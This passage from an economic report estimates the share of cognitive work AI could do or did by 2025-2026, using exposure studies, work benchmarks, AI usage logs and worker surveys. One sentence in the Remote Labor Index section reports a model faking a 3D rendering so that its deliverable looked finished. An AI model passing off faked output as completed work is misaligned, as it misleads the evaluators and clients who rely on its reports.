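The reported 11.7 percent is below the lower limit for Davidson's threshold, which is about 14 percent of all pay. The paper is not entirely clear about whether the 11.7 percent includes technology occupations. If it does not, the total is 13.9 percent, almost exactly at the lower limit.

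The other study deliberately ignores what AI can currently do. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI often finds hard what people find easy, and the reverse. One explanation is that evolution had far longer to perfect movement and perception than mathematics. Schaal therefore had AI models score about 19,000 O*NET tasks on four properties that should affect how easy they are to automate in the long run:

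- how much people differ in their ability to do the task, as a sign of how recently the skill evolved
- how much data exists for training an AI on it
- how much it depends on tacit knowledge, which people cannot easily put into words
- how much more efficient the human brain is at it than an artificial neural network

Management, science and engineering occupations had the highest exposure scores, and maintenance, agriculture and construction had the lowest. The scores describe how automatable a task is in principle, so they do not measure how much of the work AI could do in 2025.

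The study is more useful as a check on the rating method. Schaal used completely different instructions from Eloundou and colleagues but found a correlation of 0.72 with their ratings, and takes this as evidence that language models rate tasks reliably. The correlation shows that the ranking of tasks does not depend much on the wording of the instructions. But in both studies a language model read the same O*NET descriptions, so both could contain the same mistakes. A correlation also does not show whether the two sets of ratings agree in level, since it would be perfect even if one set were twice as high as the other for every task.

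### The case that AI had passed 20 percent

The best argument from exposure studies counts only the work that AI could do almost completely. On the automation scale, AI could do 90 to 99 percent of the work for more than a quarter of US employment, and all of it for another 1 percent. Counting the first group at 95 percent gives about 25 percent of all labour, or more if the total excludes physical work. This avoids the problem with halved time, because people would do at most a tenth of each task.

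The argument is stronger because the ratings are old. They describe what AI could do with models of GPT-4's generation, and AI improved a great deal between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Software companies also had more than two years to build the tools that raters had only imagined. If AI had reached 25 percent in 2023, it could hardly have been below 20 percent in 2025.

The starting figure is weak because people and GPT-4 judged written descriptions of tasks, and nobody tested the AI on the tasks themselves. Some of GPT-4's ratings on the simpler halving test are hard to believe. It rated every task of a mathematician as directly exposed, meaning that ChatGPT alone could halve the time the task takes without loss of quality. When extra software was allowed, GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as exposed in every task, including accountants, journalists and legal secretaries. Human raters found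 only 15 such occupations.

The guidance may have encouraged generous answers. In one example, a computer scientist applies "theoretical expertise and innovation" to create new technology. The guidance labels this task as directly exposed because a language model can learn theoretical expertise during training. But inventing something takes more than knowing the theory, and a rater who followed this example would tend to credit AI with any task that depends on knowledge.

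The automation scale also has the problem of missing software because, according to Acemoglu, it covers both what AI could do at the time and what it could do with further software and other advances. The 25 percent figure already includes tasks that depend on this software, so if firms built some of it by 2025, adding their work to the figure as further progress would be double counting.

Exposure ratings do not measure whether using AI would be profitable or whether firms could adopt it within a year. The table shows what fraction of the exposed work would have to meet Davidson's conditions for AI to reach his 20 percent threshold.

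| Estimate | Exposed share of US labour | Fraction needed if all pay is for cognitive work | Fraction needed if 70% of pay is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra and colleagues, without technology jobs | 11.7% | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Acemoglu | 20% | 100% | 70% |
| Work that AI could do at least 90% of | 25% | 80% | 56% |
| Arnon | 40% | 50% | 35% |

Acemoglu and Arnon both assume that 23 percent of exposed tasks can be profitably automated, which is too low to reach the 20 percent threshold in any row of the table. But that figure comes from a study of computer vision, and exposure ratings can't provide a better one because the raters never saw whether AI's work was good enough to use.

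## Tests of AI on real work tasks

Several research teams have given AI systems tasks from real occupations and had experienced people judge the results. The best models of 2025 did as well as experts on more than 70 percent of the tasks in one test, but completed only about 4 percent of the projects in another.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI built and released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 US occupations. It covers the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5 percent of US GDP. In each sector, it includes the five occupations with the highest total pay among those that were mostly digital, meaning that an OpenAI model classified at least 60 percent of their O*NET tasks as digital. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

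Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, the expert's finished work, and often reference files. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote as a spreadsheet. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

For a public set of 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's work with the expert's. They weren't told which was which, though they may sometimes have recognised a model by its style. They spent over an hour on each comparison. The main score, the win-or-tie rate, is how often the grader thought the AI's work was at least as good as the expert's.

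When the benchmark launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, 47.6 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 39 percent, and its older GPT-4o scored 12.5 percent. Scores then rose quickly. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison for Epoch AI, gives 71 percent for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and 74 percent for its Pro version. According to the comparison, OpenAI has not stated how many graders it used for scores after the original paper.

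Work that loses to an expert's can still be usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-rate a sample of GPT-5's losses, about 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Most of the others described work that was usable but weaker than the expert's, and in 23 percent of ratings the new rater preferred the AI's version. If the sample was typical, fewer than a fifth of all GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use, so it would pass about 80 percent of tasks on a "good enough to use" standard, compared with 39 percent on an "as good as an expert" standard.

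### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on whole freelance projects. The researchers came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. They collected 240 projects, mainly by buying past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five product animations, based on photographs. Freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project, at a median cost of $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

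The test excluded projects that required talking to the client or working in a team, and work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The remaining projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and lean towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling.

An AI completes a project if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators judge each project and the majority decides. They agreed 94 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because almost every project fails. Evaluators who each passed 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time. However, the researchers rechecked all the work that evaluators had passed.

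When the test launched in October 2025, the best system was Manus, a commercial AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own). It completed 2.5 percent of the projects. These were mostly cheap ones, and together they were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991. Its score weighted by pay, as on Davidson's scale, was therefore 1.2 percent.

The first tests may have understated what the models could do because, according to Brand and Burnham, each agent had only one hour per project and little relevant software. The testers had fixed many of these problems by the time they evaluated Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, but it still completed only about 4 percent of projects.

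| Model or agent | Year of release | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 1.7% |
| Manus (launch version) | 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | About 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 15.8% |

The last three scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a top score of 16.1 percent in early July. Part of the increase comes from a better set-up, which now gives agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticises drafts until they improve. The 2025 models might have scored somewhat higher under these conditions, so the table probably exaggerates how much the models themselves improved in 2026.

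The Center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had calibrated on earlier models. The judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom, which evaluators could catch only by opening the 3D file. These results are a reason to be cautious about the exposure studies in which a language model estimated what AI could do.

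### The MIT worker evaluations

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of occupations, but only on text. The MIT FutureTech team started with 18,786 O*NET tasks and had GPT-4 select those where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10 percent. This left 11,768 tasks, or 62.6 percent. The success rates therefore don't cover the other 37 percent, where AI probably does worse.

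GPT-5 then turned the tasks into short scenarios of about 150 words. Each scenario had to include all the information needed for an answer, and the AI had to be able to answer in text alone. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 evaluations of answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

The evaluators were US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They confirmed that the scenario was realistic, then rated five answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them. They did not know that AI had written the answers. A rating of 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits.

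| Quality bar | Answers that met it, average of all 41 models |
|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient, no edits needed | 60% |
| At least as good as an average worker | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker | 27% |

The best models did better than these averages. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, their success rate at the lowest bar rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

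Average success was highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69 percent, and lowest in legal work, at 49.8 percent. It was about 56 percent in management, business and computing. The test probably covered only the written side of repair work, such as reports and instructions, so the results don't show that AI was better at repairing machines than at managing people. Weighting the results by pay would probably lower the success rate, since AI did worse in several of the best-paid fields.

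### Why the scores differ so much

Task length accounts for little of the gap. Mertens and colleagues found that making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 7 percentage points. The median task in their data takes 2.75 hours, and the average Remote Labor Index project takes about ten times as long. By their estimate, that difference should reduce a 70 percent success rate to the low sixties, still far above 4 percent. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that AI did no worse on long projects than on short ones. Length seems to matter more in GDPval, where AI did best on tasks of under two hours, and in programming, where the research group METR measures progress by the length of task AI can complete.

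The standard used to judge AI's work explains part of the difference between the MIT study's results and the others. MIT's evaluators judged whether an answer was usable, without comparing it to a professional's. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI's work with a professional's, yet GPT-5.2 scored 71 percent on GDPval and 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index.

The gap more likely comes from the type of work. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, while most Remote Labor Index projects require visual or audio work. Mazeika and colleagues describe videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a house that changed appearance between views. About 18 percent of deliverables had corrupted files. Anyone who opened the files would notice many of these faults, but the agents were poor at checking their own work. They did better at writing reports, coding interactive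 charts, editing audio and designing logos.

Judging whole projects also lowers scores. Suppose a project has ten parts, a client rejects it if any part is bad, and AI gets each part right 70 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, AI completes 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, of such projects. This can't be the whole explanation for the low scores, because longer projects presumably have more parts, yet their success rates weren't lower. Still, judging whole projects makes the Remote Labor Index too strict a measure of Davidson's capability share, which counts each part separately.

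In other respects all three tests are easier than real work, because somebody has already defined the task and collected the information. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's prompts to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, mixes the relevant files with unrelated ones. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and take about two hours. The top score in February 2026 was 30 percent, according to Brand and Burnham. The developers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so the unrelated files are not the only reason for the low score.

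### One researcher's attempt to automate his job

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how one of its researchers tested AI on three tasks he chose from work he had already done. In early 2026 he spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each task, using tools mostly based on models from late 2025. He judged the results by whether he would use them himself.

- *Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters.* Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, quickly made a working site. But many of its predictions were far from the real model's, and some features were missing.
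- *Writing an article from survey data.* Claude Opus 4.5's first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. After two rounds of feedback, with about 40 comments, there were still so many small errors that he would rather have started again.
- *Moving a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch's website.* This usually takes him two hours. Claude's browser extension struggled to copy and paste. OpenAI's Atlas browser copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes.

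None of the three results was usable, even though GPT-5.2 had already matched experts on most GDPval tasks. The researcher gave AI an even chance of completing the website task by late 2027, moving the article by mid-2028 and writing it by around the start of 2029.

The trial is tiny, and its tasks were deliberately chosen to be hard for AI. An hour of trying is also much less than the year Davidson allows for adapting the work. Software written specially to transfer articles might well have solved the third task in 2025. On Davidson's rule, AI would also get credit for the parts it did well, such as copying the main text. The trial is therefore better evidence that AI could not take over ordinary work without the work being adapted than that AI had automated less than 20 percent of cognitive tasks.

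### From a test score to a capability share

A rough conversion is

capability share ≈ success rate × share of cognitive pay that the tested tasks represent.

This gives AI no credit for work outside the test. It also assumes that weighting the results by pay would not change the success rates.

For GDPval, the figures from Chopra and colleagues in the previous section imply that total US pay is about $10 trillion, so the 44 occupations account for roughly 30 percent of it. For the MIT study, the table assumes that the 62.6 percent of tasks that passed the screening account for 62.6 percent of pay, which is a rough guess made without data on hours. Nobody knows what share of pay the Remote Labor Index represents, so the table uses the most generous assumption, that AI would do equally well on all cognitive work. As before, the last column assumes that 70 percent of pay is for cognitive work.

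| Test and models | Quality bar | Success rate | Capability share if all pay is for cognitive work | Capability share if 70% of pay is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | As good as an expert | 47.6% | 14% | 20% |
| GDPval, GPT-5.2 (2025) | As good as an expert | 71% | 21% | 30% |
| MIT, best models of 2025 | Usable without edits | 70% | 44% | 63% |
| MIT, all models | As good as an average worker | 49.7% | 31% | 44% |
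| MIT, all models | Better than an average worker | 27% | 17% | 24% |
| Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | A client would accept the whole project | About 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 (2026) | A client would accept the whole project | 15.8% | 16% | 16% |

GPT-5.2's result on GDPval and the MIT results at the two lower quality bars exceed 20 percent in both columns. Claude Opus 4.1 barely reaches 20 percent, and only under the narrower definition of cognitive pay. No Remote Labor Index result reaches it, even with the most generous assumption and a model from 2026.

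The MIT figures are the least certain. A task passed the screening if AI could save a tenth of the time it takes, so the written part that the study tested may be only a small part of the task. At a success rate of 70 percent, AI reaches the 20 percent threshold only if the written parts account for at least 46 percent of the paid work in the screened tasks, or 32 percent on the narrower definition. The study does not measure how much of the work the written parts account for.

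The GDPval figures have a similar problem. They count all the pay in the 44 occupations, but as little as 60 percent of an occupation's tasks may be digital. If that were true of all 44, every GDPval figure in the table would fall by two-fifths and none would reach 20 percent. But the calculation also assumes that AI can do none of the work in other occupations that are neither manual nor service jobs, which account for roughly 40 percent of US pay. Even with the reduced GDPval figure, GPT-5.2 would reach 20 percent of all pay if it could do about 18 percent of the work in those other occupations, or only 3 percent on the narrower definition. It is therefore plausible that AI passed the threshold by December 2025 for self-contained work with full instructions, even at an expert's standard of quality.

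A more basic difficulty is that a 50 percent success rate can mean either that AI does half the tasks correctly every time or that it does every task correctly half the time. A firm could hand over half the tasks in the first case, but in the second it could not safely hand over any without checking all the work. The MIT results suggest that unreliability was a serious problem, since even the best models reached 80 percent success only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

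Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what checking would cost. In their simplest scenario, an expert has the AI try a task once, checks the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

time with AI = AI's time + checking time + (1 − success rate) × time by hand.

On average, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to check the AI's version. GPT-5 took about 5 minutes per task and succeeded 39 percent of the time. If experts tried GPT-5 first and redid the failed tasks by hand, they would need an average of 5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a saving of 11 percent. Using GPT-4o in the same way would have taken longer than working without AI, so it would have failed Davidson's profit test.

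Putting GPT-5.2's 71 percent into the same formula, with the times unchanged, raises the saving to 43 percent. The model would then be worth using on tasks like these, though people would still do more than half the work. The formula also leaves out the time needed to write a full request and collect the files, which GDPval's experts had done in advance.

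## What records of AI use show

AI companies have records of the tasks people choose to give AI, whereas work tests use tasks that researchers have prepared. Some companies have published analyses of these records. The records are mainly evidence of the realised share, the percentage of cognitive work that AI does in place of people. The most detailed analysis is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports published since early 2025 on how people use Anthropic's Claude models.

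### From conversations to tasks

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) analyzed a million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, leaving out business customers. An analysis tool that runs on Claude assigned each conversation to the best-fitting O*NET task, working down a hierarchy from broad groups to single tasks.

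Matching a conversation to a job task shows what the conversation was about, but not who was asking. A question about diet may count towards a dietitian's task even if it came from someone trying to lose weight.

Handa and colleagues counted people as using Claude for a task if the task appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. By this standard, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36 percent of occupations, at least half in 11 percent and at least three-quarters in 4 percent. In physical therapy, which barely reached a quarter, people used Claude for research and patient education but not for hands-on treatment.

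Fifteen conversations in a million is a low threshold. If people have about 200 million conversations a week on Claude.ai, an outside estimate discussed below, a task needs only about 3,000 a week worldwide to qualify. The 36 percent figure therefore reflects how widely people have tried Claude and provides almost no evidence of how much work it does.

Claude also sorts the conversations by how the person worked with it:

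- *Automation:* the person hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document"), or hands it over and then asks for changes.
- *Augmentation:* the person works through the task with Claude, asks it to check their own work, or uses it to learn something.

In the first sample, 43 percent of conversations counted as automation and 57 percent as augmentation. These figures use a looser definition of automation than Davidson's. If someone has Claude edit an email and then asks for a more casual tone, the conversation counts as automation, even though the person read and judged two drafts.

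The percentages are also shares of AI conversations, not of all work. If people used AI for 2 percent of the world's translation and delegated half of that to it, the automation share for translation would be 50 percent, but AI would have automated only 1 percent of all translation.

### The waves of 2025 and 2026

Later reports repeated the analysis with new samples and added traffic from Anthropic's API, which businesses and developers use to build Claude into their own software. The figures for the ten most common tasks in January and August 2025 come from a timeline by the technology site FAUN.dev.

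| Sample | Ten most common tasks, share of chats | Automation, share of chats | Automation, share of API use |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | 43% | Not sampled |
| August 2025 | 23% | About 50% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 24% | Just under half | More than half |
| February 2026 | 19% | Slightly less than in November | Much less than in November |

People used Claude for a wider range of tasks as 2025 went on. In November, Anthropic observed more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, about a sixth of those in O*NET. By then, in 49 percent of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. But this figure is cumulative and can only rise, because a task that qualified in one sample still counts in later ones. It barely changed in February 2026.

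Computer and mathematical tasks were the largest category throughout, making up 37 percent of chats in the first sample, 40 percent in March 2025 and 35 percent in February 2026, although such jobs account for about 4 percent of US employment. Anthropic (2026) attributes part of the recent decline to coding work moving from the chat site to the API, largely through Claude Code, so the decline doesn't mean that programmers were using AI less.

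That move makes the records harder to compare over time. Claude Code splits one piece of work into many small API calls, and the classifier labels each call as a separate task. The same job can therefore appear as one conversation on the chat site and as dozens of records in the API data.

The product people use also affects how much of a task they hand over to AI. In the June 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) compared sessions that produced a blog post or article. The median session had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat products but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic found that the requests were similar, so a rise in automation may partly reflect people switching products rather than AI becoming able to do new tasks.

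### Observed exposure

In March 2026, Anthropic combined its records with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to create a measure called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if the ratings class it as exposed, with or without extra software, and if Claude's records contain enough work-related use of it. Covered tasks get full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if it is augmentation. For each occupation,

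observed exposure = sum over tasks of (share of working time × weight).

Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, and data entry workers had 67 percent. About 30 percent of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, were in occupations that scored zero. Computer and mathematical jobs as a group had an observed exposure of 33 percent and a theoretical exposure of 94 percent.

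The 33 percent does not measure the share of computing work that Claude does. In the invented economy, for example, clerks spend 18 of their 40 hours entering invoices. They would score 45 percent once Claude's records contained enough automated invoice entry, whether Claude entered most of the world's invoices or one in ten thousand.

The 61-point gap is also a poor measure of how far use lags behind capability. Part of it comes from the scoring, because an occupation would score only 50 percent if people used Claude for every task but always worked alongside it. Another part arises because the records cover one company's products, and many people use a competitor's. The rest could reflect slow adoption or tasks that AI can't do well. Anthropic mentions legal constraints, the need for specific software and human checking as possible reasons. It gives the example of authorising drug refills,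 which the raters considered fully exposed but which never appeared in Claude's records.

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic asked users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and linked about 9,700 responses to the records. The answers tended to be higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. This question is closer to Davidson's capability share than either exposure measure. But the respondents were regular Claude users, about 30 percent of them in computing jobs, so their answers don't represent the whole workforce. The answers also describe AI in spring 2026, not 2025.

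### The IMF working paper's $2.7 trillion

None of these measures divides AI's work by the total amount of work. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, come closest. They use the Anthropic data to estimate what it would cost to pay people for the time that AI saves:

annual value = conversations per year × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage,

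calculated for each task and country and then added up. For February 2026 they get $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of the combined GDP of 86 countries. The range is $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion.

Fan and Nguyen illustrate their method with the task of modifying existing software, which accounted for 4.3 percent of the conversations. They assume 800 million AI conversations a week on all platforms, so about 34 million involve this task. According to the Anthropic data, a person needs 3.54 hours to do it alone and about 18 minutes with AI. This saves 3.24 hours per conversation, or 111 million hours a week. At the average US wage for computing jobs, $50.89 an hour, the time saved is worth $293 billion a year. The full calculation uses each country's wages.

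The table converts the estimates into shares of pay. It uses Davidson's assumption that half of GDP goes to workers and, as before, shows a second version in which 70 percent of pay is for cognitive work.

| Estimate | Value per year | Share of GDP | Share of all pay | Share of cognitive pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $1.2 trillion | 1.5% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| November 2025 | $1.5 trillion | 1.9% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
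| February 2026, low | $1.6 trillion | 2.0% | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| February 2026, central | $2.7 trillion | 3.4% | 6.8% | 9.7% |
| February 2026, high | $6.1 trillion | 7.7% | 15% | 22% |

Only the high estimate for February 2026 exceeds 20 percent, and only as a share of cognitive pay. Even that result is doubtful, because the appendix table with the range gives $2.9 trillion for the central case instead of $2.7 trillion. With a central case of $2.7 trillion, the same assumptions give a high estimate of $5.6 trillion, almost exactly 20 percent of cognitive pay.

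These figures are time savings minus the time people spend checking AI's work, so they would be lower than the realised share even if the inputs were right, though the inputs are a bigger problem.

**Hours saved.** Claude estimated from the transcripts how long each task would take with and without AI, and nobody timed the work. To test the effect of errors, Fan and Nguyen used the extremes of the confidence intervals for these estimates, and the total stayed between $2.5 trillion and $2.9 trillion. But the intervals don't show whether Claude's estimates are too high on average, because they could be just as narrow if every estimated saving were twice the true one.

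The software example implies a 92 percent cut in working time. A 56 percent cut, roughly the speed-up in the GitHub Copilot trial that Acemoglu left out of his average, would save about 2 hours per conversation instead of 3.24. Models have improved a lot since that trial, so the actual saving may be between these two figures.

Fan and Nguyen use wages to value conversations, even when the user wasn't working. In the week they used for February 2026, Anthropic classified 42 percent of Claude.ai conversations as personal and 12 percent as coursework. But 96 percent of the classified conversations matched an occupational task, so the calculation included nearly all of them. For example, helping a student with coursework counts as saving 2.5 hours of paid work in education.

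If only work conversations are counted, and are assumed to be worth as much as the average conversation, the $2.7 trillion falls to about $1.2 trillion, or 3 percent of all pay. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because work conversations tend to involve more valuable tasks.

**Number of conversations.** Anthropic doesn't publish user numbers, so Fan and Nguyen estimated weekly Claude conversations from an outside estimate of 18.9 million monthly users. They assumed that half of these users are active on any given day and have three conversations each, which comes to about 200 million conversations a week. But half is the top of the 30 to 50 percent range they cite for productivity software. At 30 percent, the total would be about 120 million, lower than the 150 million in their low scenario.

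To include other companies' AI, they divided the 200 million by 25 percent, their estimate of Claude's share of professional use. They based that estimate on Claude's strong position among businesses and programmers. Its share of consumer web traffic is only 3 to 4 percent. Dividing by 3.5 percent instead would raise the total to about $19 trillion, nearly half of all pay in the 86 countries. That total is not credible, but it shows how much the result depends on Claude's share of professional use, which nobody has measured.

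The growth between November and February is uncertain for the same reason. Fan and Nguyen inferred it from monthly visits to Claude.ai, which rose from 176 million to 288 million, and assumed that Claude's market share stayed constant. Any users that Claude won from competitors therefore count as growth in total AI use. If total use had not grown in those three months, the November figure would be about $2.5 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion.

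**Business API use.** The estimate leaves out use through the API, where automation is most common. In a footnote, Fan and Nguyen value Anthropic's API traffic alone at about $1.14 trillion a year. Adding it would raise the central estimate to $3.8 trillion, or just under 10 percent of all pay. But they inferred the number of API conversations from Anthropic's revenue, assuming 34 cents per conversation, and valued only half of them. This implies that each valued conversation saves more than $70 of labour, which is hard to believe when many are fragments of a larger coding job.

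Some of these errors push the estimate up and others push it down, and Fan and Nguyen call the estimate indicative. The calculation is most consistent with AI saving a few percent of paid work in late 2025. It gives little support to a realised share of 20 percent, but it is too rough to distinguish 2 percent from 6 percent.

The world average also hides large differences between countries. The central estimate is 4.2 percent of GDP in high-income countries, or about 8 percent of pay, compared with 0.6 percent of GDP in middle-income countries. China is not included because Anthropic doesn't operate there.

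### Records from Google and Microsoft

In July 2026, Google published a study covering its Gemini app, the Gemini API and AI Mode in its search engine. Richter quotes the main findings in *AI May Not Cause Total Jobs Armageddon Afterall*, an article on the blog Wolf Street. People used Google's AI in 68 percent of occupations, which account for 88 percent of US employment, but in the median occupation with any use, they used it for only 21 percent of tasks. They used it for more than three-quarters of tasks in only 3 percent of occupations, close to the 4 percent that Handa and colleagues found among another company's users.

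Google classified less than 10 percent of conversations about non-routine cognitive work as attempts to automate a task from start to finish, while Anthropic's automation share for chats was close to half. Much of the difference probably comes from how the companies define automation. Google has a separate category for drafting part of something, while Anthropic counts many such requests as automation if the person gives little further input. Google's figure also excludes routine work, which may be easier to hand over to AI. Google's category seems closer to Davidson's idea of automation, but it counts attempts whether or not they succeed.

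Google's records also show cognitive work in manual jobs, which studies of office jobs miss. Car technicians and industrial mechanics used AI to interpret test results, find electrical faults and inspect machinery for wear, often by giving it images or video. But nearly a third of heavily physical occupations showed no AI use.

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft studied the company's Copilot assistant to measure how applicable generative AI is to different occupations. Applicability is useful for ranking occupations, but like observed exposure, it does not measure the share of work that AI does.

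### What happens outside the conversation

A log ends when the person closes the window, so it doesn't show whether they sent the email Claude wrote, rewrote it or threw it away. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data how people use Claude's output. If a manager asks for five versions of a job advertisement and uses only one, the log still contains all five.

Some of the work AI does would not have been done without it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, most of the gains they described came from producing more rather than spending less. About half of the gains came from doing existing work faster, and the rest from better products or new services. At one dental practice, an AI agent answers late-night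 calls that used to go to voicemail. Nobody had been paid to answer those calls, though in a usage log this would look like automated reception work.

The interviews also show replacement that a chat log could miss. Interviewees described in detail 100 internal tools they had built with AI, and 80 of them automated tasks people had once done by hand. If such a tool runs without calling an AI model, the log records one programming session and none of the work the tool does afterwards. The interviews can't be used to correct the 2025 figures because they describe 2026 and the companies were not a representative sample.

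Records of AI conversations, however detailed, don't include the total amount of work done, which is needed to calculate the share that AI automated. In Claude's records, more than a third of chats in early 2025 concerned computing, but this could be true whether AI wrote 2 percent of all new code or 40 percent. Finding the actual share requires a count of all the code that people and AI wrote, which an AI company can make for its own programmers but not for its customers.

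## Worker and firm surveys and the hours AI saves

Surveys of workers, unlike usage records, cover the total amount of work. Researchers can ask a sample of all workers, including those who never use AI, how long they worked last week and how much longer the same work would have taken without AI. By this measure, generative AI saved American workers 2.0 percent of their hours in late 2025.

### The Real-Time Population Survey

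That figure comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run online every quarter. About 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64 answer each round. They belong to a commercial panel and receive a small payment, so they are not a random sample of the population. The researchers set quotas for characteristics such as age, education and income, then weight the answers to match the government's monthly household survey, as described in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). In earlier checks, the results also agreed with official data on things the researchers had not adjusted for, including earnings and working from home.

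The economists have asked about generative AI since August 2024. In November 2024 they added a question for people who had used it for their job in the previous week. These people had to imagine that they had not had access to it, and estimate how many additional hours they would have needed to complete the same amount of work. St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) gives the first answers:

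| Extra hours needed without AI | Share of users, November 2024 |
|---|---|
| One or less | 33.0% |
| Two | 26.4% |
| Three | 20.1% |
| Four or more | 20.5% |

For each user, the economists divided the extra hours by the hours the person had worked. The average was 5.4 percent, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The average for all workers was 1.4 percent, counting those who had not used AI as zero. The next table has the later values from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, which Bick, Blandin and Deming last updated in August 2026.

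| Survey round | Time savings, as a share of all hours worked |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1.4% |
| February 2025 | 1.6% |
| May 2025 | 1.8% |
| August 2025 | 1.7% |
| November 2025 | 2.0% |
| February 2026 | 2.2% |
| May 2026 | 2.2% |

Most of this growth came from new users. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 27 percent of workers in late 2024 had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the figure at 39.2 percent by the second quarter of 2026. Dividing the hours saved by the share of users gives an average saving of about 5.5 percent of a user's hours in May 2026, hardly more than in November 2024. This is surprising, because AI improved a great deal in those 18 months. People who started late may have had less to gain, which would hide larger savings among the early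 users. The survey's answer brackets may also hide some of the growth, because the highest is "four or more" hours.

The economists also estimate that the share of working hours people spend using AI grew from 4.1 to 6.3 percent over roughly the same period. The latest figures imply that each hour of work with AI saved about 20 minutes. The St. Louis Fed article used the 2024 data to calculate that workers were 33 percent more productive in the hours when they used AI. This is close to the average gain in several randomised experiments, so the workers' survey answers are at least plausible.

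The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports similar results from a March 2026 survey. In it, 55 percent of workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, and 70 percent of those had used it in the previous week. That is about 39 percent of all workers, almost exactly the figure in the Real-Time Population Survey. The Bureau also asked a nearly identical question about extra hours. A quarter of the previous week's users said AI had saved them less than an hour, 31 percent said one to two hours, 15 percent three to four, and 15 percent more than four. If the last group saved five hours on average, AI saved about 1.8 percent of all working time.

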